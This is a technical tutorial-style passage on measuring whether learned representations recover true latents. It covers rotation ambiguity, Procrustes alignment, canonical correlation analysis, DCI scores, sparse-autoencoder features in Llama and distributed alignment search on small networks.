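The latents must also change at similar speeds. Suppose a slow latent has correlation 0.99 across views and a fast one 0.97. The degree-2 polynomial of the slow latent then has correlation 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so encoding it gives a lower loss than encoding the fast latent. With only d coordinates available, an encoder that optimizes its objective well drops the fast latent and loses that information. Klindt and colleagues saw trained encoders do this in simulations.

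### A near-perfect code with a very low MCC

To test the theorem at scale, Klindt and colleagues generated observations from up to 4,096 Gaussian latents by passing them through a stack of invertible nonlinear layers. They built the encoder from inverse layers of the same kind, with learned weights, so that any failure would come from training and not from an encoder that was too simple. For comparison, they trained encoders with InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss. The last column below is an estimate that isn't from their paper.

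| Latents | Linear R², raw observation | Linear R², LeJEPA code | Linear R², InfoNCE code | Estimated MCC of a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.739 | 0.9999 | 0.567 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 0.749 | 0.9998 | 0.704 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.763 | 0.9996 | 0.720 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.727 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.768 | 0.9994 | 0.727 | 0.06 |

With 1,024 latents, a linear probe explains 76 percent of the latents' variance from the raw observation and 99.96 percent from the LeJEPA code. The value for 4,096 latents required larger training batches. With 256 observations per batch, fewer than the number of coordinates, SIGReg estimated the codes' distribution poorly, and R² fell to 0.663.

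That failure is a rare case in which the cause of a low linear R² is certain. The generator and the encoder are both invertible, so the code cannot have lost any information. Nonlinear encoding alone explains why the 0.663 and the InfoNCE scores are low. Klindt and colleagues attribute the low InfoNCE scores to keeping the kernel width fixed as the number of latents grew, which made the similarities between codes vanish and left the loss with no useful gradient.

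Klindt and colleagues don't report MCC, but we can estimate it for a random rotation. If h(z) = Qz, the correlation between a latent and a coordinate is the corresponding entry of Q. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix behave roughly like Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√d, so the argument behind the null floor applies again, and the best match for each latent is about √(2 log d / d). For 1,024 latents this is 0.12. A code of pure noise would get about 0.04 on the 10,000 samples that Klindt and colleagues used, but about 0.12 on only 1,024 samples. With that few samples, chance correlations would also raise the rotated code's score, to about 0.16. An experimenter who looked only at MCC could easily mistake an almost perfect code for a useless one.

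The rotation does no harm for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner finds the same plan in the code as in the true latents if its costs depend only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance between the current state and a goal. This result does not cover the household robot described earlier, because the robot acts on a single coordinate, which a rotation can change.

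### What unlabeled data can and cannot settle

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the length of z, so rotating z leaves its distribution unchanged. If every latent has the same ρ, the joint distribution of the two views doesn't change either. For any orthogonal matrix U, we can describe the same world with latents z̃ = Uz and the generator g̃(z̃) = g(Uᵀz̃). Since g̃(z̃) = g(z), both descriptions produce the same pairs of observations with the same probabilities. More data doesn't help distinguish them, because a method that receives only observations has the same input in both cases.

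Statisticians have known a linear version of this problem for decades. In factor analysis, which models data as a noisy linear mixture of Gaussian factors, it is called "factor rotation" (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). Linear independent component analysis (ICA) avoids it by assuming that the latents are not Gaussian. LeJEPA instead relies on the Gaussian distribution, the one case in which linear ICA fails, to guarantee a linear code, but this leaves the rotation unknown.

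The argument above assumes that g̃ is no less plausible than g. Zheng and colleagues show that the rotation becomes detectable if we drop that assumption. Suppose one latent affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 2 and 3, so there are four dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each rotated latent affects all three pixels, so there are six. Their method, DSReg, takes a code that is already a rotation of the latents and searches for the further rotation with the fewest dependencies. They prove that this recovers each latent up to order and sign if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and if the effects on any one variable don't cancel when latents are mixed. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. If two latents affect the same set, counting dependencies cannot separate them.

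Differences in the latents' speeds can also reveal the rotation. If the latents have correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_d across views and the code is Qz, the covariance between the two views' codes is Q diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Qᵀ. When the correlations are all different, the eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of Q, up to order and sign, and the experimenter can compute them without labels. The speeds must still be close enough for the code to be linear, which for two latents means that the smaller correlation must exceed the square of the larger.

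### Finding the rotation when the latents are known

An experimenter who generated the data knows the latents, so they can fit the rotation with the standard method, orthogonal Procrustes. Let Z be the table of latents, with one row per sample and one column per latent, and let C be the table of codes, with the same shape.

1. Subtract the mean from every column of Z and C.
2. Compute the d × d matrix M = CᵀZ.
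3. Take its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries.
4. Set R = UVᵀ. The aligned code is CR.

This R is the orthogonal matrix that minimizes ‖CR − Z‖², the total squared difference between the aligned code and the latents. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R, −2 tr(RᵀM) = −2 tr(Σ VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries are at most 1, and the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

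Procrustes distinguishes the rotating encoder from the other two encoders with the same MCC. For the rotating encoder, M is proportional to the rotation, so R reverses it exactly and the MCC rises from 0.775 to 1. For the cubing and lossy encoders, M is diagonal with positive entries, so R is the identity and the MCC stays at 0.775. A score that improves after Procrustes therefore points to a rotation, if the improvement holds on new samples. A rotation of 1,024 coordinates has 523,776 free parameters, so with too few samples Procrustes can partly align even noise.

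R is orthogonal by construction, so it can't show whether the true map is orthogonal. To test that, the experimenter has to fit an unrestricted matrix A from latents to code and look at its singular values, the amounts by which A stretches space along different directions. If they are all equal, A is a rotation apart from overall scale. If any is zero, the linear part of the code has lost a direction. If they differ but none is zero, A distorts the latents but is invertible. For example, the code (z₁ + z₂, z₂) has singular values 1.62 and 0.62. A linear probe recovers both latents exactly, but the best rotation explains only 74 percent of their variance.

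Klindt and colleagues report the root-mean-square deviation of the squared singular values from 1. At 1,024 latents it is 0.023 for LeJEPA, so a typical singular value is within about 1 or 2 percent of 1, as the theorem requires. For InfoNCE it is 4.0, which doesn't by itself prove distortion, because a perfectly rotated code scaled up 2.24 times in every direction would also give 4.0.

Canonical correlation analysis, unlike Procrustes, doesn't need the code and the list of latents to have the same length, so it is useful when the latents occupy only a subspace of a larger code. It transforms the codes and the latents separately so that each has uncorrelated columns with unit variance, then takes the singular value decomposition of the covariance between them. The singular values, called canonical correlations, lie between 0 and 1. The largest is the highest correlation that any weighted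 sum of coordinates can have with any weighted sum of latents, and each later one is the highest that remains among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The columns of U and V give the weights for the transformed columns.

For independent latents, the average linear R² is the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by the number of latents. An average of 0.5 over eight latents could mean four canonical correlations of 1 and four of 0, or eight of 0.71. In the first case, a linear map can recover a four-dimensional subspace of the latents exactly from the code, while in the second it can explain only half the variance in every direction. Every invertible linear map of the code leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, so distinguishing a rotation from a distortion still requires the singular values of A.

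Klindt and colleagues produced the first pattern by giving an encoder four coordinates for eight latents. The linear R² was 0.49 for predicting the latents from the code and 0.98 for predicting the code from the latents. The second score shows that the code is nearly a linear function of the latents. If a four-coordinate code is a linear function of eight independent Gaussian latents, four directions are missing and no decoder can recover them. An encoder that cubes each latent instead gives an R² of 0.6 in both directions.

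### Rotations between separately trained models

Procrustes can also compare two networks when nobody knows the true latents. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied it to nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m, each started from different random weights. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a vector of 512 numbers. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's vectors and used it to reconstruct the others' vectors. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven positions in the network (a negative value is worse than always guessing the mean). After each pair of models was aligned with one Procrustes rotation at each position, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, without any retraining.

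The large recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the models share the same features, because an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well when only their mean and covariance are right. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained to match brackets, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors also had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A stricter test is whether the same autoencoder feature becomes active on the same words in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so a rotation accounts for only part of the difference between the models.

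McCann also argues that the rotation is orthogonal and uniformly random. The evidence for orthogonality is that R is orthogonal to four decimal places, but Procrustes always returns an orthogonal matrix. McCann doesn't report the singular values of an unrestricted linear fit, which could test the claim. In an online summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize the claim of randomness in particular. That claim rests partly on the distance between R and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99, compared with 32 for a random rotation, and partly on the eigenvalues of R, which are spread evenly around the unit circle. A matrix that shifts each coordinate by one place would also have a distance of about 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues.

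McCann rules out a simple reordering. The nearest permutation matrix was 29.6 away from R, so the matched entries of R average only 0.14. The formula above for a random rotation gives 0.16 at this size, which suggests that the MCC estimates in the table are about right.

One of McCann's other results doesn't fit a random rotation. When each model had its own sparse autoencoder, the autoencoders' decoder directions matched closely across models, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. A random rotation between the two spaces would have rotated these directions too, and the best match among 4,096 features would have a cosine of only about 0.18. McCann argues that only the encoder depends on the rotated axes, but the encoder and decoder work in the same space. A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little during training,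 though McCann doesn't say how they were initialized.

### A robot joint that a linear probe cannot read

Klindt and colleagues also trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. The two joint angles are the latents, and the code has two coordinates. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution with ρ = 0.99, linear R² was 0.95, and the encoder recovered both joints about equally well. They then used pairs of frames from recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy, and the results depended strongly on the time between frames.

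| Frames apart | Shoulder ρ | Shoulder ρ² | Wrist ρ | Linear R², shoulder | Linear R², wrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

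When the frames are one or two steps apart, a linear probe recovers almost nothing about the wrist. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to the recordings not meeting the theorem's assumptions. The wrist spends much of its time near its two limits, so its distribution has two peaks instead of one. The two joints also change at different speeds, and both barely change over short gaps.

The approximate version of the theorem shows why small changes are a problem. It bounds the average squared distance between the code and the nearest rotation of the latents by D + (ε + D)², where ε measures how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated with unit variance, and D is the excess alignment loss divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ). An excess loss of 0.001 gives a D of about 0.01 when ρ is 0.95, but about 0.5 when ρ is 0.999. At short gaps, an encoder can therefore be far from linear and still have almost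 the lowest possible loss. This explains why the guarantee fails, but it does not show whether the encoder dropped the wrist or encoded it nonlinearly.

The difference in speed suggests that the encoder dropped the wrist angle. If the angles were Gaussian, the squared shoulder angle would replace the wrist angle in the code whenever the shoulder's ρ² exceeded the wrist's ρ. The shoulder's ρ² is larger in the table for gaps of up to eight frames, but not for gaps of 16 or more. The rule fits the first two rows well. It fails at eight frames, where the wrist has an R² of 0.78, but there the two values differ by only 0.002, and the real angles aren't Gaussian.

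Klindt and colleagues also mention wrapping, which affects the two joints differently. The shoulder can turn all the way around, and 13.6 percent of its recorded angles lie more than half a turn from zero. An image doesn't show how many full turns the shoulder has made, so no encoder can recover that part of the latent. The wrist stops at 2.79 radians in either direction, so wrapping can't directly explain its score. Wrapping could still explain it indirectly if the encoder used both coordinates for the sine and cosine of the shoulder angle, leaving none for the wrist.

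The encoding could also be nonlinear. At either limit of the wrist's range, the forearm folds back to nearly the same place, since the two positions are only 40 degrees apart. An encoder might therefore store how far the wrist bends but not in which direction. A linear probe for the angle would then recover nothing, although the code would still determine the cosine of the angle.

The wrist's score of about zero may also be partly a failure to generalize to unfamiliar poses. Klindt and colleagues fitted the probe on training images but tested it on images of Gaussian-distributed poses, and for the recordings these distributions differ. The mismatch must have affected some scores, because the R² for predicting the code from the angles fell to −0.47. A linear fit with so few weights and 10,000 images could hardly do that badly on new images from the same source.

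Two tests would help to separate these explanations, if the experimenter fitted them on one set of recordings and scored them on another from the same policy. One is a linear probe for the sine and cosine of each angle. High scores for both shoulder functions and low scores for both wrist functions would mean that the shoulder had filled the code. If only the cosine scored high for the wrist, the code would have kept how far the wrist bent but not in which direction. Klindt and colleagues say they ran such a probe but don't report its results. They also write that negative scores would indicate a code that holds the raw angles. This is wrong for the Gaussian poses they used for testing, because the raw angle predicts its own sine with a linear R² of 0.85.

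The other test is to predict the wrist angle from the code with a nonlinear decoder. A high R² would prove that the code contains the information. A low R² would be unusually strong evidence that the information was lost, because the code has only two coordinates and thousands of images would cover it densely. Even a simple decoder that looks up the nearest known code would then come close to the best possible accuracy. Klindt and colleagues don't report such a test for the arm, although they trained small neural networks as probes on photographs. They did build most of what the test requires, because they turned planned paths in the code back into arm positions by looking up the nearest code in a library of 10,000 images with known joint angles. Applying the same lookup to single images from the recordings, with a library drawn from other recordings, would show how much information the code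 contains about the wrist angle.

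## Gender and occupation in a language model's activations

A language model's activations hold far more than two variables, so compressing them to two coordinates discards almost everything, and the training objective determines what remains. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) compared three objectives on short biographies with two known latents, the person's gender and the income level of their occupation. One of the resulting codes has almost the same MCC as a pair of sparse-autoencoder features, but for a different reason.

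### The task and the three objectives

The 20,000 biographies come from BiasBios, a public dataset that labels each person's occupation and gender (male or female only). Goyal and colleagues used US salary statistics to sort the occupations into high, medium and low income. They then simulated how a biased model would answer when asked whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The answer is usually yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For medium-income occupations, it depends on gender. This gives four behavior classes: high, medium male, medium female and low.

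For each of three language models, a small network was trained to turn the model's final-layer activations into a two-coordinate code. The autoencoding objective is to reconstruct the input from the code. Autoencoding plus prediction also requires a linear classifier to predict the behavior class from the code. The paper describes its own method as combining class prediction with a sparsity constraint, without a reconstruction term.

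The constraint relies on the fact that, for any two classes, some pair of people differ in only one latent. For example, a high-income woman and a medium-income woman differ only in occupation level. For each pair of classes, training therefore looks for a shift δ with a single nonzero entry and minimizes

min ‖c′ − c − δ‖²,

where c and c′ are codes from the two classes and the minimum is over a few sampled pairs. Together, the shifts must use both coordinates.

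Goyal and colleagues prove that, if the log-odds between classes are linear in the latents, perfect class prediction recovers the latents up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Adding the constraint leaves only the latents' order and scale undetermined. In theory, then, the prediction code should be a linear mixture of all the latents, and the constraint should only have to change its axes.

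### Reading D and I together

For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models, the scores were as follows.

| Two-coordinate code | MCC | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoding plus prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Prediction plus sparsity constraint | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Two sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

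It helps to read I before D, because D describes which coordinates a predictor relies on, and this means little if the predictor barely works. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) tested both scores on codes built from the true labels of robot-arm photographs. With a small neural network as the predictor, a linear mixture of the labels had a D of 0.13 and an I of 1.0, while labels with added noise had a D of 0.97 and an I of 0.89. Mixing therefore lowered D without lowering I, while noise mainly lowered I.

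Goyal and colleagues saw the mixing pattern in simulations that passed two Gaussian latents through fixed formulas. When the formulas were nonlinear and combined both latents, the autoencoding code had an MCC of 0.67, a D of 0.0 and an I of 1.0. Adding prediction raised the MCC to 0.76 and D to 0.02, and left I at 1.0. The two latents determined the whole observation, so the code had nothing else to store.

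The mixing in these codes may be an invertible linear map other than a rotation. With two uncorrelated latents, a rotation can't reduce MCC below 0.71, but other invertible linear maps can reduce it almost to 0.5. For example, the code (2z₁ + z₂, 2.1z₁ + z₂) has an MCC of 0.68 and a D close to 0. Its coordinates are almost identical, so recovering either latent requires both.

In Llama, the prediction code also has a D near 0, but its I is only 0.84, compared with 0.98 for the constrained code. A change of axes can't explain this difference. The predictor's difficulty with mixed coordinates probably doesn't explain it either, since even random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time, had an I of at least 0.99 on the linear mixtures that Eastwood and colleagues built. The rise in MCC from 0.54 to 0.81 therefore seems to reflect both better-aligned axes and more information.

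MCC penalizes a code for representing a discrete latent with a continuous coordinate, which may explain why the constrained code's MCC looks low next to its I of 0.98. For example, if a coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1, with all men below 0 and all women above, it identifies gender perfectly, but its correlation with gender is only 0.87.

### The predictor behind I and its chance level

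Goyal and colleagues don't say which predictor they used to compute I, or what score an uninformative code would get. They cite *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018), which allows either a linear predictor or a random forest.

The choice of predictor matters because a linear predictor can't distinguish nonlinear encoding from missing information. Eastwood and Williams scored codes for rendered images of a teapot, and the normalized prediction error for a variational autoencoder's code fell from 0.37 with the linear predictor to 0.09 with the random forest. The choice can also change which code appears more informative. The code from another image model, InfoGAN, had a lower error than the autoencoder's with the linear predictor (0.23) but a higher error with the random forest (0.13).

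The simulations suggest that Goyal and colleagues used a nonlinear predictor. When each observed variable was a nonlinear function of only one latent, their constrained code had D and C of 0.97 and an I of 1.0, but an MCC of 0.91. If a linear predictor had recovered each latent almost exactly while relying almost entirely on one coordinate, that coordinate would be nearly a multiple of the latent, and the MCC would be close to 1. A nonlinear predictor fits these scores because it can recover a latent from a coordinate that is a curved function of it. (This assumes that they measured the error relative to each latent's variance.) If they used the same predictor for the biographies, a low I is fairly good evidence of missing information, as it would be for the robot arm's two-coordinate code.

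Mueller and colleagues note that the software for DCI-ES defines I as the accuracy of a probe. If Goyal and colleagues did the same and the groups were equal in size, a predictor that ignored the code would be right about gender half the time and about the occupation's income level a third of the time, for an average chance score of 0.42. Unequal groups would raise that score. For example, it would be 0.49 if 54 percent of the biographies were of one gender and 44 percent were at one income level.

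On this reading, the autoencoding code's I of 0.49 may mean that the code contains almost nothing about either latent. Its MCC of 0.06 supports this, since pure noise would score about 0.04 on each of the five groups of 600 test biographies that Goyal and colleagues used for significance testing. If I were a linear R², 0.49 would mean that the code explained about half the variance. That is hard to reconcile with the MCC, which limits the average linear R² to between 0.01 and 0.02 unless the two coordinates are strongly correlated.

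Autoencoders with very short codes can lose latents even when the data vary in little else. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders on the robot-arm photographs, which vary in seven labeled ways, and found an I of 0.75 with five coordinates, 0.92 with seven and 0.99 with ten. Biographies vary in far more than two ways, so an autoencoder is unlikely to use its two coordinates to encode gender and income level.

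### What the prediction code probably leaves out

The prediction code may lack information about gender for occupations that are not medium-income. The behavior class always determines the income level, but it determines gender only for medium-income occupations, and a code containing only the class would be enough to predict the class perfectly.

If I is accuracy and the groups are of equal size, the predictor would score 1 for income level, which it would always get right. It would get gender right for the medium-income third of the biographies and for half of the rest, so it would score 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 for gender. Its I would be the average of the two scores, 0.83. The reported values were 0.85 for DistilBERT, 0.83 for Qwen-7B and 0.84 for Llama, although the MCCs of the same three codes ranged from 0.32 to 0.69. The match could be a coincidence, since Goyal and colleagues report neither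 the group sizes nor separate scores for the two latents. But it suggests that the prediction code has lost the gender of people in high- and low-income occupations, and that its low MCC reflects both mixing and missing information.

This loss is consistent with the theorem that class prediction recovers both latents, because the theorem assumes that class probabilities vary smoothly with the latents. Under that assumption, a high-income man would be slightly more likely than a high-income woman to fall into the medium male class, so a code that reproduced these probabilities would have to keep gender. In the biographies, every high-income person belongs to the same class, so the training data contain no such differences.

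The sparsity constraint favors keeping gender in the codes for all biographies. If all high-income biographies had the same code, shifting it along the occupation axis couldn't produce both the medium-income male and medium-income female codes, because those codes differ in gender. The constrained code may also have benefited from the lack of a reconstruction term, which would have competed for the same two coordinates.

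One easy test would be to predict gender from the prediction code separately at each income level. If the explanation is right, accuracy will be high for medium-income occupations and no better than guessing for the others. Repeating the comparison with networks chosen in a different way would also help. Goyal and colleagues chose the size of the compressing network by its D on validation data. This method requires the true latents, and it may have favored networks with a higher D over ones that kept more information.

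### Two features from a sparse autoencoder

The sparse-autoencoder features in the table have an MCC of 0.51, close to the prediction code's 0.54, but an I of only 0.56. They come from LlamaScope, a public set of sparse autoencoders trained on Llama's activations. Goyal and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the behavior class from all 32,000 features of an autoencoder and kept the two most predictive features.

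An invented example shows how features can have an MCC near 0.5 but carry little information about the latents. Suppose one feature is active for 40 percent of women's biographies and no men's, and another is active for 43 percent of high-income biographies and no others. With equal groups, each feature has a correlation of 0.50 with its latent. But neither feature is active for most biographies, and the best predictor is right about gender only 70 percent of the time and about income level 48 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 59 percent, not far above the 42 percent expected from guessing.

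Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with other selections of features, which makes it possible to see where the information disappears.

| Features kept, out of 32,000 | D | I |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 on average, at most 0.68 | 0.95 on average |
| Enough for an I of at least 0.95 | 0.41 on average, at most 0.46 | at least 0.95 |
| The best one for each latent | at most 0.76 | 0.62 at the layer with the highest D |
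| The best two for the behavior class | 0.08 on average, at most 0.49 | 0.57 on average |

The averages are over Llama's 32 layers. Since the autoencoder computes its features from the activations, the high I of the full set shows that the model hasn't lost information about gender or income level. Most of the loss comes from keeping only two features, and it remains large even with the best feature for each latent. The constrained code also has two coordinates but reaches an I of 0.98, so the small number of coordinates doesn't explain the loss by itself. Each of the code's coordinates can combine information from the whole activation vector, while a single feature may cover only part of a concept.

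Goyal and colleagues suggest that the features are finer-grained than the latents, which agrees with the splitting that Mueller and colleagues found. About ten features were usually enough for the probes in that study, but with ReLU autoencoders, the simplest type, the probes were still improving at 50.

The D values in the table are less informative. The main comparison uses the layer where the two selected features have their highest D, 0.49, but their average over layers is only 0.08. The D of the full feature set isn't comparable with that of a two-coordinate code, because extra coordinates can raise D without any unmixing. D also depends heavily on the predictor. For raw pixels, which are not considered disentangled, Eastwood and colleagues measured a D of 0.22 with a neural network and 0.84 with a random forest.

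### Whether Llama uses the two latents

The behavior classes come from the dataset's labels, not from Llama's answers, so a high I shows that Llama's activations contain gender and income level, but not that either affects what Llama writes. This information may require little processing by the model. According to the post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a probe on the same dataset can be about as accurate when its only input is the average of the word embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer. Removing gender-related words was enough to stop that probe from relying on gender.

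High D and I scores also don't guarantee that someone can change one concept without changing others. Mueller and colleagues tested this on sparse autoencoders for two smaller language models, whose features had high D and I. They set the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its maximum value, then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. On average, the target concept changed by only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined change in the seven to nine values of the other concepts, such as "past tense" or "negative sentiment". Even at the low end, those values each changed on average only about half as much as the target. Still, a feature that predicted a single concept often affected several when changed.

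## An equality-solving network that fails interventions on single neurons

The swaps behind IIA test whether a network uses a latent, which a probe can't show. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied these swaps to a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network made no mistakes, but when they copied the values of groups of neurons from one input to another, the output changed as it should in at most 73 percent of cases, where guessing gives 50 percent. After they rotated the hidden layer, the figure rose to 100 percent.

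The latents here are intermediate results of an algorithm, such as whether the first two objects are equal. The code is the list of activations in one hidden layer, with one coordinate per neuron.

### Interchange interventions step by step

An interchange intervention compares a network with an algorithm that might explain it.

1. Write down the algorithm and pick one of its intermediate variables.
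2. Pick the part of the network that supposedly holds this variable, such as one neuron.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the value of the chosen part.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the chosen part with the recorded value, and let the computation finish.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, which gives the answer that the network should now produce.
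6. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Averaged over many pairs, this check gives the IIA:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network(base, part ← source) = algorithm(base, variable ← source)],

where N is the number of pairs and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm has several variables, the experimenter can take each one from a different source in the same run.

### An "and" network in two bases

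Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, two neurons and no nonlinearity. It computes "and": the output should be true only if both inputs are 1. The algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then combines them. The network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs true if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive.

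| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

All four answers are correct. Suppose the first neuron holds V₁, with [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the answer should be true. In the network, the first neuron changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.94. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as false.

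The swap works if the experimenter first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees. The base then becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward gives (0.60, 1.28). The network then outputs 0.08, which counts as true. The network contained both variables, and the first attempt failed only because it used the wrong axes.

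Despite this failure, the first neuron's full IIA is 15/16, or 0.94, because the swap succeeds for the other 15 combinations of base and source. IIA, like MCC, needs to be compared with a baseline. A swap with no effect would score 12/16 here, because the right answer changes in only four of the combinations.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. The experimenter chooses a layer and a number k of dimensions for each variable, and starts with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix R. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, DAS multiplies both hidden vectors by R, copies k entries from the source to the base, multiplies the result by R⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts R, but not the network's weights,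 to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer.

If k is 1, R matters only through one unit vector v, and the swap turns the base's hidden vector h into

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the source's hidden vector. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

DAS finds the rotation that makes swaps work, whereas Procrustes alignment finds the one that best matches the latents. Both are linear, so a latent that the network encodes nonlinearly can still have a low IIA after DAS. Researchers can replace R with a nonlinear map, but that creates other problems.

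### The hierarchical equality network

The network receives four objects, each a random vector, and outputs true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The network has three hidden layers and classified every test input correctly, including inputs with objects not used in training. The natural algorithm checks whether the left and right pairs are each equal, then compares the two results. The table gives the IIA when those two results are the algorithm's variables.

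| Neurons in the layer | Dimensions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Best window of adjacent neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

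The methods in the last two rows don't mix neurons. For the 0.73, Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a nearby matrix that only reorders neurons and flips signs. For the 0.60, they tried windows of adjacent neurons. Neither method tries every grouping, so a better grouping may exist. The 0.60 is also doubtful because the paper reports the same nine window scores, digit for digit, for an unrelated language model, which suggests a copying error.

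The scores for learned rotations are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and the training set had 640,000 pairs. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, where it raised IIA above chance only when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. The rise from 0.73 to 1.00 therefore reflects something the network learned.

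In layer 1, one dimension per variable gives 0.88 and eight give 1.00. With eight, the two subspaces fill the whole 16-neuron layer, yet swapping one changes only its own variable.

No subspace size helps much in the later layers, probably because the network has already combined the two equalities by then. If layer 3 held only the final answer, a swap could produce only the base's answer or the source's, and each would be right about half the time. The separate equalities would then really be missing from layer 3, even though layer 1 has them. Training a nonlinear decoder to read the left equality from layer 3 could test this.

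A perfect IIA also doesn't mean that the network stores the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace of layer 9 had an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation separated out a part of that subspace that encoded the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently held the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the equality network, the same test on the left-equality subspace gave an IIA at chance level.

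### Learning the size of the subspace

Trying every k is impractical for a large model. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the rotation. It numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and assigns variable j the stretch between two learned boundaries, b_j and b_{j+1}. Coordinate k is swapped with weight

sigmoid((k − b_j)/β) × sigmoid((b_{j+1} − k)/β).

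When β is large, the weights change smoothly between 0 and 1 at the edges of the stretch, so gradient descent can move the edges. Training gradually shrinks β until each weight is close to 0 or 1, and the final evaluation rounds the weights.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which correctly judged whether a price lay between two limits 85 percent of the time. An algorithm that checks the price against each limit had an IIA of up to 0.86. An algorithm that measures the distance from the midpoint reached only 0.70, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. Each successfully aligned variable needed 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. For the algorithm with two checks, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA at one well-aligned position from 0.83 to 0.53.

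### Other reasons for a low IIA

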